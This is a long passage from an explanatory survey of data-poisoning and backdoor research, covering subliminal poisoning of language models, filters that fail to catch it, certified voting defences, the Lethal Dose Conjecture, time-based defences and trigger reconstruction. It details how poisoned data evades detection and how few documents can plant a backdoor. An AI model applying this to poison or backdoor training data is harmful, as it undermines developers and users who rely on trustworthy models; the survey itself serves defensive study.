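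The experiment assumed that developers would collect the altered files. To check whether the labels would change in practice, Yang and colleagues uploaded 60 files to VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines. The number of engines that flagged the harmless files rose from none to about 26 on average, enough for many dataset builders to label them as malware. For real malware the number fell from 52 to 29, which is still too many for a harmless label, so the test does not yet support the attack that would hide malware.

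### Defenders who know the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender who knew exactly how an attack on language models worked could filter it out. They instructed one model to write short answers to ordinary requests while feeling great affection for a chosen subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. After removing every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, they fine-tuned four models, including the one that had written the answers, on the rest. They then asked each model 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counted how often it named the chosen subject.

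Each figure in the table is an average over the four models and four subjects. For models trained on clean answers, the average was below 1%.

| Defence | What the defender had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | Nothing | 56% |
| Removing answers with unusually frequent words | An ordinary dataset for comparison | 52% |
| The same | A clean version of this dataset | 53% |
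| Removing answers that a language model flags | A suspicion of poisoning | 53% |
| The same | A full description of the attack and its subject | 48% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | No knowledge needed | 36% |

Even with the full description, the language model flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Without the description, it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so nearly all of the flags on poisoned answers may be false alarms.

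The same kinds of filter worked on older attacks. They caught every sample containing a conspicuous trigger word, and the word-frequency filter removed no clean samples. In another test, a language model that knew the code used in 1,035 poisoned samples removed all of them and kept all 1,035 clean ones. The filters therefore work when each poisoned sample contains something recognisable, which Draganov and colleagues' samples apparently do not.

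Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed on the one model tested, with success rates of 36% to 78% for spectral signatures and 30% to 64% for activation clustering. These failures are weaker evidence against the two methods, because every sample in the main datasets was poisoned. A filter that looks for an unusual minority cannot find one in such a dataset, and no defender would set a count-based defence for a poisoning rate of 100%. The results for the informed language model are more informative, because it judged each answer against a description and did not need a clean majority.

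Draganov and colleagues also made a half-clean dataset with a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed language model and rewriting. They did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned answers, and their method has so far worked only with short answers.

This attack depended on the poisoning rate, unlike the gibberish backdoor, which needed about 250 documents whatever the size of the training set. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data, without finding the poisoned samples, but would need a lot of data they had good reason to trust.

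## Why a fixed number fails when the attacker can add more

Wang and Feizi's argument against count-based defences has four steps:

1. A count-based defence protects a model against at most τ poisoned samples.
2. When a developer scrapes data from the web or collects it from users, nothing keeps an attacker below τ.
3. Each additional poisoned sample costs the attacker little.
4. An attacker can therefore exceed τ, possibly within a short time, and the defence may then stop working.

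This describes an open crawl of the web well but fits some other datasets badly. What happens to a defence once poisoning exceeds τ depends on the kind of defence.

### Beyond the limit

A certificate rules out successful attacks only up to a certain size, so a larger attack might still fail. The proof behind partition voting assumes that one poisoned sample controls a base model. If it takes ten, an attacker facing a certificate of 45 needs about 460 samples instead of 46. The larger number helps the defender only if 460 samples are much harder to get than 46.

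Robust training can get much worse beyond the number it was set for. Halder and colleagues analyse a learner that clips extreme values. Clipping at a low level M throws away information from rare clean samples, while clipping at a high level lets each poisoned sample pull harder. In the simplest version of their formula, with every constant set to 1, the error in the learner's estimate is

1/M + εM

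where ε is the poisoning rate. If ε is 0.01%, the best level is 100 and the error is 0.02. If the attacker then raises ε to 1% and the defender leaves M at 100, the error becomes 1.01. Lowering M to 10 would bring it down to 0.2, but the defender would have to know the new poisoning rate to choose that level.

### Where a limit is credible

Some datasets do have a credible limit on poisoned samples. In a curated collection, an editor approves every item and the collection then closes, so an attacker has to deceive or recruit an editor for each poisoned sample. With verified contributors, such as the 500 annotators in the earlier example, the limit follows from how much work each person gets and how many might be conspiring.

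A quota per source works only if an attacker can't easily add sources. A crawler that keeps at most 100 pages from each website limits the owner of five websites to 500 pages, but the owner can add a sixth website, and 100 more pages, for a few dollars. The same quota is much more effective when the sources are hospitals, because hardly anyone can set up a fake hospital.

Even a credible limit can be too high to use. Suppose 20 hospitals supply 5,000 scans each, and the developer is confident that at most one is compromised. That hospital could alter 5,000 scans, which count as 10,000 changes. Partition voting would need at least 20,000 parts of five scans each to certify against that many changes. The developer would do better to train one base model per hospital. A compromised hospital could then change only one vote in 20, however many of its scans it poisoned.

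The amount of Wikipedia an attacker can poison is also limited. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of up to 6.5%, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that share would amount to about 418,000 documents of the length they used, far more than the 250 their backdoor needed.

The cost of another sample also varies, from a fraction of a cent in the newest image datasets to several dollars in the oldest. Wang and Feizi's argument is therefore strongest for large, recent datasets collected from the open web, which are also the hardest for developers to inspect.

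### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

A better defence might conceivably tolerate any number of poisoned samples. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies how fast the attack budget can grow with the training set before learning becomes impossible. The attacker knows which input the model will be given and replaces up to b of the m training samples so that the model gets it wrong.

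If the number of poisoned samples b grows more slowly than the training set size m, for example as the square root of m, every class of rules that is PAC-learnable from clean data remains learnable, with certificates. The proof uses partition voting with about √(bm) parts. As m grows, each base model gets more data and the attacker controls a smaller share of the votes. With 10,000 samples and b = 100, there are 1,000 parts of ten samples, and the attacker can affect at most 10% of them. With 100 million samples and b = 10,000, there are a million parts of 100 samples, and the attacker can affect at most 1%.

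If b is a fixed share of m, however small, this fails for some tasks. In Gao and colleagues' counterexample, the data lie on two circles, one above the other, with different labels. The learner has to separate the circles with a flat surface that passes through the midpoint between them. To attack one point, the attacker flips the labels in a short arc around it and in the arc diametrically opposite. A tilted surface fits the altered data perfectly, so a learner that can learn such surfaces gets the attacked point wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the attacker can still relabel everything in both arcs.

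The attacker can do this to any point on the circles, one at a time, so the error under targeted attacks approaches 100%, even though each attack spoils the labels only in two short arcs. An attacker with the same budget who wants to raise the average error does far less damage, roughly in proportion to the share of samples replaced. According to Gao and colleagues, a learner that withstands the targeted attacks must have an error at least on the order of that share.

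That result concerns the worst distribution of data. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a linear classifier can provably withstand an attacker who replaces a fixed share c/√d of the training samples. With 100 dimensions and c = 0.01, the attacker can replace 0.1% of the samples, and given enough data, about 95% of predictions are still correct and certified.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers data that no available rule fits perfectly, and proves that an attacker who controls a share η of the data can add an error on the order of √(dη), where d is the dimension of the problem. This bound does not depend on the size of the training set, so a larger dataset cannot remove the extra error unless it also reduces the attacker's share.

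These theorems help a developer whose dataset grows while the attacker's total stays fixed or grows more slowly, but not one facing an attacker who adds samples as fast as everyone else.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the best learner for a particular task needs n clean samples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N.

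More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner gets the chosen input right with a set probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any learner, some attack uses on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and removals to make the learner's answer no more likely to be right than a random guess. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the training set, such as one that always answers "cat", because poisoning can't affect them.

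Each input has its own n. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8. An attacker should therefore need fewer poisoned samples to change the answer for an 8.

Suppose N is 50,000 and n is 500. N/n is then 100, but the conjecture does not specify the constant, so the true limit could be 30 or 300. Drawing 500 samples at random from the poisoned set shows why the threshold should be somewhere around there:

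| Poisoned samples among 50,000 | Average number in a draw of 500 | Draws that contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

Suppose a defence trains many models, each on a random draw from the training set, and takes a vote among them. With ten poisoned samples, most draws can be large enough to learn from and still contain no poison, so the vote should be right. With 1,000, almost every draw large enough to learn from contains poison. This is only an intuition, since a single poisoned sample in a draw may do no harm.

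### The total-variation argument

A more rigorous argument compares two possible worlds in which the right answer differs. In the earlier mailbox example, where 5% of messages are invoices, the user regards invoices as legitimate in one world and as spam in the other. The learner has to infer from the data which world it is in.

The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here it is 0.05, because "the next message is an invoice labelled spam" has a probability of 5% in one world and 0% in the other. Wang and colleagues prove two facts about δ:

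samples needed to tell the worlds apart ≥ c/δ

average changes needed to make one world look like the other = δN

where c is a constant that depends on how confident the learner has to be. Both come from the same construction, which pairs each sample from one world with a sample from the other so that the two differ only with probability δ. A learner that sees far fewer than 1/δ samples will probably see none that differ. An attacker has to change only the samples that do.

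For the invoices, 1/δ is 20, so the learner needs on the order of 20 messages to see one. In a mailbox of 2,000, the attacker relabels about 100 invoices, which is the mailbox size divided by the same 20. The adversary in the nasty-noise example needed only 50, because a tie was enough. The conjecture leaves its constant unspecified, so a factor of two doesn't affect it.

The second fact, which does not depend on the conjecture, is that whenever two plausible worlds give different answers for an input, an attacker who can make δN changes defeats every defence that relies on the training data alone, however good its algorithm. Outside knowledge can prevent this, for example if the mailbox owner tells the filter that invoices are legitimate.

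### What has been proved

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture fully for two artificial tasks. In one, the learner knows which samples belong together and must match labels to groups. With k groups, it needs on the order of k samples. The attacker can defeat it by swapping the labels of two groups, which alters about 2N/k samples in a training set of N. For 100 groups and 50,000 samples, that is about 1,000.

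When the inputs are unrelated, the learner can only memorise them. With 1,000 equally common inputs, it needs on the order of 1,000 samples. The attacker removes every copy of the target, about 50 of 50,000 samples.

The paper also analyses classes that form round clouds of points, but its proof for this case has a gap. It proves an upper bound on the number of changes an attack needs and a matching lower bound on the number of clean samples a learner needs. If the learner needs many more samples than the lower bound, N/n is smaller than the number of changes the attack uses, and the conjecture does not follow.

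A simple calculation suggests that this matters when labels are noisy. Suppose users disagree about a type of newsletter, and 55% of its labels are "spam". A learner needs about 160 labels before the majority is right nine times out of ten. With 10,000 labels, N/n is about 60, but an attacker would have to insert about 1,000 "legitimate" labels to overturn a simple majority vote. As opinion gets closer to an even split, the ratio of the number of labels the attacker needs to N/n grows without limit, so no single constant covers every case. The conjecture is therefore better as a guide to tasks with clear answers than as a general law. Even in this example, though, adding 10% more data is enough to overturn the vote.

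*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out a different limitation, which is that the conjecture, like a certificate, concerns one input at a time. Attacks on different inputs may need different poisoned samples, so using the conjecture to predict the damage from an availability attack would give an overestimate.

### What the conjecture means for voting

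If the conjecture holds, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender can divide N samples into N/n parts of n samples each, just enough to train an accurate base model. With 50,000 samples and parts of 500, there are 100 votes. If 80 are for the right label and 20 for a rival, the certificate covers 30 changes, compared with a conjectured limit on the order of 100. Better ways of counting votes could improve this only by a constant factor, so any larger gain would require a learner with a smaller n.

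Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images to give a network more variety. The base models reached about the same accuracy as before with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on German traffic signs, so they could divide the data into more parts. At similar accuracy, the number of changes they could certify roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. They credit the distortions, but they also trained for three to five times as many epochs and changed other training settings, which may explain part of the gain.

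Wang and colleagues also looked at nearest-neighbour classifiers, which had certified against more poisoned samples than partition voting when the defender accepted low accuracy. Those classifiers compared pictures by the directions of their edges, a fixed measure that requires no training. When the researchers gave the base models the same measure, partition voting did about as well. The nearest-neighbour classifiers' advantage had come from needing fewer training samples, as the conjecture predicts.

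Gains of two or three times, though large for research on certificates, are small compared with what an attacker can add when each sample costs a fraction of a cent.

### Why 250 documents can still be enough

For a fixed n, the conjecture's limit grows in proportion to the dataset, but about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor regardless of how much clean data the model trained on. These results seem to conflict. The following explanation is inferred from both papers and is not a finding of either.

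The conjecture puts an upper limit on how much poisoning even the best possible defence can tolerate. Souly and colleagues trained their models without a defence, and an undefended model can fail long before that limit. The conjecture is therefore consistent with ordinary training picking up a backdoor from the same number of documents at every size.

Clean data relevant to the trigger is also scarce. Here n is the number of samples a learner needs to respond correctly to an input containing the trigger, which may be far more than it needs for ordinary text. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 100 million clean documents, and the learner can learn what follows it only from those documents. Then n is on the order of 100 million, and N/n is roughly the number of clean documents that contain the phrase, or three in a dataset of 300 million. If the attacker made up the phrase, that number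 is zero however large the dataset is.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) supports the point about scarcity. It proves that, when clean data thins out in every direction, a trigger of a given size works best if it moves inputs in the direction where the data thins out fastest. Larger triggers also work better because they move inputs further from the clean data.

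However, a language model could learn from the rest of its training data that strange strings rarely turn sensible text into gibberish, rather than treating each string as a separate fact to memorise. In that case n might be small, and a defence that used this knowledge could tolerate far more than 250 poisoned documents. Measuring how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs changes when clean documents also contain the trigger would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

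### Raising the attacker's cost

An attacker who can exceed a limit still has to pay to do so, and the price depends on the dataset. To exceed a certificate of 45 changes, someone buying expired domains has to replace at least 23 pictures, because each replacement counts as two changes. At the average prices for a $1,000 purchase, that costs about 12 cents in LAION-400M and $120 in PubFig.

Some defences also remain reasonably effective as the number of poisoned samples increases. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports the following attack success rates (%) for a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10. ABL is a training method that tries to isolate and unlearn poisoned samples, and Neural Cleanse looks for triggers in the trained model.

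| Poisoned samples | No defence | Spectral signatures | ABL | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.8 | 18.7 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| 100 | 93.6 | 20.2 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| 250 | 96.7 | 23.5 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| 500 | 98.4 | 24.2 | 34.8 | 30.6 |

Poisoning ten times as many samples raised the attack's success rate against a defended model by only five to seven percentage points. The attack poisons the pictures closest to the boundary between classes first, and the paper suggests that the later ones are easier to detect. The small increase is good evidence that exceeding an expected number doesn't always cause a defence to collapse. But the test poisoned at most 1% of the training set, which the defences may have been set to handle.

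*BackdoorBench* (2024) compares attacks and defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Defences that filter out poisoned samples tend to miss more of them at higher rates, so more of the backdoor survives. Fine-tuning the trained model on clean data, however, can weaken a backdoor more when the poisoning rate is very high. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the poisoned model fitting clean data less well. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly classified 99% of the clean samples reserved for fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning had more to correct and changed the model more.

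### Whether larger attacks are easier to notice

An attacker who adds more samples also leaves more evidence. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the usual focus on poisoning rates of 5% or less to an outside attacker's need to avoid alerting the developer. A dishonest developer does not have this constraint and can poison the whole training set, so somebody who downloads a finished model cannot assume that the rate was 5% or less.

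The evidence from detectors is mixed. *PiDAn* (2022) describes a detector that identified the poisoned class whenever the poisoning rate exceeded 10% but missed it at 5%. At 5%, however, the attack success rate also fell, to 65% on ImageNet pictures and 80% on traffic signs. Other attacks need far less than 5%, so an attacker can often keep the poisoning rate low without losing much effectiveness.

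Methods that look for isolated samples can get worse as the attacker adds more poisoned samples, because those samples become neighbours of one another, as with deep k-NN. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested several such methods on models that match pictures with text. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one method ranked every poisoned sample as less suspicious than every clean one. A defender who knew the rate could have reversed the ranking and caught them all. Two others stayed fairly stable up to 5% and worked at higher rates when they compared each sample with more neighbours. Choosing how many neighbours to use again requires some idea of how many poisoned samples to expect.

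*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) likewise found activation clustering, spectral signatures and ABL quite sensitive to poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. Counting labels does not help much either. Chen and colleagues considered looking for a class with suspiciously many samples, but the classes in their clean face data already varied so much in size that extra samples in one would not have stood out.

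Adding samples can even make each one less conspicuous. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes the choice with a budget curve, the weakest trigger that achieves a given attack success rate at each poisoning rate. It studies how this curve behaves as the poisoning rate π approaches zero, in the form

trigger strength ∝ π^(−γ)

where γ measures how quickly the trigger has to become more visible as the attacker poisons less. If γ were 0.5, poisoning four times as many samples would allow a trigger half as strong. A person inspecting individual samples would then be less likely to notice the larger attack, while a statistical test on the whole dataset might be more likely to.

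Even that test has little signal to detect in a very large dataset. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, and a hundred times as many would still make up only 0.016% of the tokens in their largest training set. The risk of being noticed therefore restrains attackers mainly where the dataset is small or their samples share a distinctive feature.

### Limits set as a share

A defender can set the limit as a share of the dataset instead of a fixed number, so that it grows with the dataset. Partition voting can do this by keeping the size of each part constant and adding parts as the dataset grows. Tolerating a poisoned share of 0.1% requires parts of at most 500 samples.

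Tolerating a fixed fraction of poisoned data would be very effective against attacks that need a constant number of samples. A defence that tolerated poisoning of 0.1% of the tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would withstand about 155,000 of their poisoned documents. But a defence that achieved this by splitting the data among voting models would leave each model with 500 documents, and no language model can learn to write from so few. Even for an easier task, a training set of 50 million samples would require 100,000 models to vote on every prediction.

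A limit on the poisoned share also has to hold for the data the developer receives, which in an open crawl includes the attacker's pages. If the collection doubles, the developer cannot tell how much of the growth came from the attacker. With a million clean samples, an attacker can exceed a 1% limit by adding just over 10,000 poisoned ones, which would cost about $50 at half a cent each.

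## Defences that limit an attack by time

An attacker can buy more pages, accounts or domain names, but can't add pages to last year's crawl. Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* bases its threat model on this fact. The model limits how early an attack began or how long it lasted, but not the number of poisoned samples.

### Earliness and duration

In this model every sample has a birth date, the time at which it first became available for collection. The attacker may insert or remove any number of samples, but cannot give them birth dates outside the period in which the attack was active. If tᵢ are the birth dates of the poisoned samples, including any removed ones, and t_end is the time at which data collection ends, then

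earliness = t_end − min tᵢ

duration = max tᵢ − min tᵢ

Suppose a shop trains a classifier on customer reviews and stops collecting them on 31 December 2025. An attacker posts the first fake review on 3 May 2025 and the last on 20 June. The attack's earliness, measured from the first fake review to the end of collection, is 242 days. Its duration, measured from the first fake review to the last, is 48 days. Neither figure depends on how many reviews the attacker posts. A removed review is dated from when it was posted, so an attacker who gets a review from 2019 deleted has an earliness of at least six years, regardless of how long the deletion takes.

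The two budgets suit different attackers. A limit on earliness is plausible in the Harlow example, because the competitor could not have started before hearing about the bid. A limit on duration suits campaigns that a platform eventually discovered and stopped, however long ago.

### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, resembles partition voting but divides the data by date instead of by hash. The defender splits time into periods, such as months, and at the end of each period trains one base model on the data from the last n periods. The latest k base models then vote on each new input.

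An attack with an earliness of τ periods cannot affect a base model whose training data ends before the attack begins. That leaves k − τ older models intact. At worst, all τ newer models vote for the same rival class. If a of the older models vote for the winning class and b vote for the rival, the prediction holds as long as

a ≥ b + τ + t

where t, as in partition voting, is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The defender checks this for every rival.

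With monthly models and k = 24, the shop's vote includes the models from January 2024 to December 2025. An attack that began in May 2025 can affect only the last eight. Suppose the 16 older models give 13 votes to "favourable" and three to "unfavourable". Since 13 ≥ 3 + 8 + 1, the prediction stays "favourable" even if the attacker wrote every review from May onwards, with a worst possible result of 13 votes to 11.

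If the attack had begun in April, the outcome would depend on how the April model would have voted without the attack. If it would have voted "unfavourable" anyway, the attacker gains nothing by controlling it. If it would have voted "favourable", the attacker could flip that vote and tie the count at 12 each.

The ceiling is again k/2, as in partition voting, but here it is 12 months, not 12 samples. Only a longer history raises it; shorter periods don't. With 104 weekly models, the vote still covers two years, so the defender can still withstand at most one year of poisoning.

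### Why duration costs more votes

An attack with an earliness of τ periods can change τ votes whatever n is, while one with a duration of τ periods can change τ + n − 1. For example, if each model trains on n = 3 months of data and the attacker poisoned only June 2025, the poisoned data is in the training sets of three models: June (April to June), July (May to July) and August (June to August). In general, the last poisoned period stays in the training data of n − 1 further models. When the attack continues until collection ends, the defender has not trained those further models yet, so the count for earliness has no n − 1 term.

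The defender also doesn't know when the attack took place, so has to check every run of τ + n − 1 consecutive models in the vote. Suppose n = 1 and the eight newest models voted 7 to 1, making the total 20 to 4. The prediction is safe from any attack that began in the last eight months (an earliness of eight months). But if some other eight consecutive models all voted "favourable", an attack in those months could leave a 12–12 tie, so the prediction is not safe from every attack with a duration of eight months.

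A larger n gives each base model more data. It does not affect the earliness condition, so a defender who cares only about earliness could train each model on everything collected up to its date. But it weakens protection against long attacks. With k = 24, raising n from 1 to 6 lowers the longest attack the defender could ever withstand from 12 months to 7.

### The news-headline benchmark

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines spanning 71 months and 41 categories. Their benchmark simulates a developer who collects data continuously and periodically deploys an updated model. The baseline accuracy was 54.09%, compared with about 2.4% for uniform random guessing.

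With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizable share of predictions withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months ahead, or that lasted 6 to 9 months. These figures are not far below the maximum of 12 months. An average month has about 2,700 headlines, so an attacker active for eight months could have replaced about 21,600 headlines and added any number of new ones. By contrast, partition voting with 24 parts can certify against at most 12 changes.

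This evidence covers one task and one source. A publisher's archive is an easy case because the publisher dates its own headlines. The advantage over partition voting also disappears if the attacker has plenty of time.

### Patient attackers

An attacker who adds one poisoned sample a month for 13 months could defeat a vote of 24 monthly models, if a single sample is enough to control a base model (the worst case that the proof allows for). A partition-voting certificate of 45 poisoned samples would cover the same attack. Temporal aggregation is stronger against many poisoned samples added over a short time, and partition voting is stronger against a few added over a long time.

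Having to wait means the attacker must know the target well in advance and keep adding samples, because each page has only one creation date. This would rule out many targeted attacks, but it would barely hinder an attacker planting a backdoor with an invented trigger, who can start at any time and use a program to post the pages.

Duration also includes the gaps in a scattered attack. Two short bursts a year apart have a duration of a year, although they touch only two months of data. When n = 1, the defender can do better by treating each month as one part in ordinary partition voting. A 20–4 vote is then safe from any seven poisoned months, consecutive or not. With n = 3 this no longer works well, because an attacker who poisons every third month reaches every model.

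Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a similar budget for a model that trains on a series of tasks without access to data from earlier ones. They limit K, the number of poisoned tasks out of a total of T. Their defence checks for abnormal changes across two consecutive model updates. When it finds one, it discards both updates, because either task could be the poisoned one.

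For linear regression, they prove that the error shrinks to zero as T grows, provided K stays fixed. The bound is proportional to K²/T, so twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks in total for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that one underlying rule fits all the clean tasks. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks. The defence detected all ten, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

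The outlook is worse if K grows in proportion to T. Hu and Duan prove that methods which learn by limiting each update's distance from the previous model then cannot guarantee convergence, if the attacker can shift the data consistently in one direction. Their example is a model that estimates a single number w* from noisy readings by repeatedly computing

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × reading

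where c is between 0 and 1 and may change from step to step. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading. If the influence of the starting estimate never fades, the model cannot get rid of its initial error. If it does fade, the average estimate approaches w* + Δ. This attacker poisons every task, so the proof does not identify the share of poisoned tasks at which protection fails.

### Attackers who react to the model

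Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attacker who watches the model as it learns and chooses each poisoned sample accordingly, as a dishonest user of a regularly updated chatbot might. They call Wang and Feizi's setting the closest to their own but object that its attacker poisons the data "in one shot".

The objection is only partly fair, because a temporal certificate covers every training set an attacker could produce within the time budget, including one built up by watching earlier versions of the model. But it covers one prediction at a time, whereas Bose and colleagues bound the average damage over an endless series of updates. Their attacker never has to stop, but they assume that each new sample is poisoned only with a fixed probability, which brings back a limit on the share of poisoned samples. They calculate their bounds for estimating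 an average and for linear classifiers.

Honest people can also unintentionally prolong an attack by copying a false claim to other websites after the attacker has stopped. The copies have later birth dates, but an earliness guarantee still covers them because they appeared after the attack began. A duration guarantee covers them only if the last copy also falls within the limit.

### Forged dates and old addresses

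Temporal aggregation works only if the birth dates are reliable. The publication date printed on a web page can't serve as the birth date because the attacker writes it. If a developer trusted printed dates, an attacker could create poisoned samples in one afternoon, date them across all 24 months, and reach every base model.

The crawler's own record of when it first fetched a page is much safer, because a crawler cannot fetch a page before it exists. But that record may be late. If an attacker posts for one week and the crawler first fetches the pages over the following six months, the recorded duration is six months. Late dates do not weaken an earliness guarantee, because they only make the attack look more recent.

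The developer can put samples without dates into the newest period, which the earliness guarantee already treats as untrustworthy. If most of the data has no dates, though, the older models will have little training data. A dataset downloaded all at once has the same problem, because the developer can vouch only for the download date.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker takes over an expired domain and changes the content served at its addresses. A developer who dates pictures by when their addresses were listed would therefore treat new poison as years old. The developer needs to date the picture itself, and can do so with a hash published with the list, because a picture that matches the hash must be at least as old as the hash. Frontrunning is much easier to handle. The attacker edits an article just before a snapshot, so if the developer uses the edit time recorded by the website,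 the attack has an earliness of hours.

An insider might instead alter samples already in storage. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends attaching a cryptographic signature to each sample and its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker can then affect only new data, and the developer can restore an earlier version known to be good.

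### Information too new to trust

Older models can protect a prediction only if they could learn the right answer from their training data. If a new type of malware appeared three months ago, 21 of the 24 monthly models were trained without examples of it. Their votes may still produce a certificate, but it would guarantee an outdated answer.

Better voting can't solve this, because a real change that began in May and an attack that began in May can produce exactly the same data, like the two worlds in the invoice example. Without outside evidence, a defence that resists long attacks must also be slow to adopt real changes. If the right answer to some input changes and n = 1, 13 monthly models must give the new answer before it is certain to win the vote, which takes more than a year.

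Accuracy suffers on other tasks because the vote leaves out too much older data. With n = 1 and k = 24, the latest vote uses only the last 24 of the benchmark's 71 months. Each base model is trained on an average of about 66 headlines per category, and on far fewer in a rare one. Raising n helps, but with the loss in duration already described.

The same conflict between safety and freshness arises on a scale of seconds in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents in a searchable store while it answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, limit how long an unchecked document can stay in the search results. New documents become visible at once, and the system hides any that a checker has not approved by a deadline T_p. The exposure of an unchecked document is therefore at most

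T_p + δ

where δ is the time the system takes to hide it. A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a queue of unchecked documents does not extend it. In one test with a 50-fold backlog, documents stayed visible for about T_p, compared with 50 times T_p when the scheduler had to wait for the checker.

In another test with a backlog, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking every document before making it visible would have avoided the exposure, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues protect the store rather than the training data. Unlike Wang and Feizi's, their time limit applies to each document separately, so an attacker who keeps submitting new documents could keep poisoned content visible for much longer than T_p. Poisoned documents that the checker wrongly approves also stay visible.

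### The cost of keeping old models

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that voting defences can require a developer to train and store thousands of models. Temporal aggregation can use far fewer. A developer who already retrains every month needs to train only one new base model each time and can keep the previous 23.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, timed ordinary partition voting with 16 base models on a reduced-size version of ImageNet. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one model on the whole dataset, but predictions were about six to eight times slower.

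For a large language model, the main drawback is again that the base models must be small. Dividing Souly and colleagues' largest training set into 24 equal periods gives each period about 10.8 billion tokens, enough to train a model with 540 million parameters. That is about 20 times the size possible with the 500 parts in the earlier partition-voting example, but still a small fraction of the original model's size.

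Souly and colleagues' smallest model had a similar amount of training data to these base models. If the base models were as easy to poison, planting the gibberish backdoor in 13 of them would take 1,300 to 3,250 documents over 13 months. This is an estimate for one known attack, not a certificate. An attacker who can generate pages automatically would probably find the wait a bigger obstacle than the extra documents.

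A developer who wants only an earliness guarantee could in principle avoid the small models by pretraining one large model on the data in date order and saving a copy at the end of each month. Data from later months cannot affect a copy saved earlier, so the 24 latest copies could serve as the base models. Generating each token would still require running 24 full-size models, and most of them would not have been trained on data from the past few months.

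## Finding and removing poison after training

A developer can also look for poisoning in the finished model without estimating how many poisoned samples the training set contained. Methods for doing this rely on other assumptions, for example that the trigger is small or that somebody has already noticed the model misbehaving.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches an image classifier for a backdoor. The defender needs the model and some clean pictures, but not the training set. For each label y, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture:

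minimise Σᵢ L(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), y) + λ‖m‖₁ over m and p

Here p is the patch's pattern, m marks which pixels it covers and how strongly, and λ sets how much weight the patch's size gets. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains why this can expose a backdoor. The attacker has trained the model to switch to one label when a few pixels change, so switching a picture to that label should take a smaller change than switching it to any other.

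The defender then checks whether one patch is unusually small. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes, they compare each patch size s with the median size:

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the smallest patches cover 12, 55, 60, 64 and 70 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5, so the 12-pixel patch has an index of 6.5 and the 70-pixel patch has an index of 1.3. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

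If the attacker had planted backdoors for three of the five labels, the sizes might be 11, 12, 13, 60 and 64. The median would then be 13, and none of the small patches would stand out. The method therefore assumes that most labels have no backdoor, however many poisoned samples there are. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that hides triggers for up to three labels in different colour channels. Neural Cleanse missed it on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet it detected a backdoor but did not recover the true triggers.

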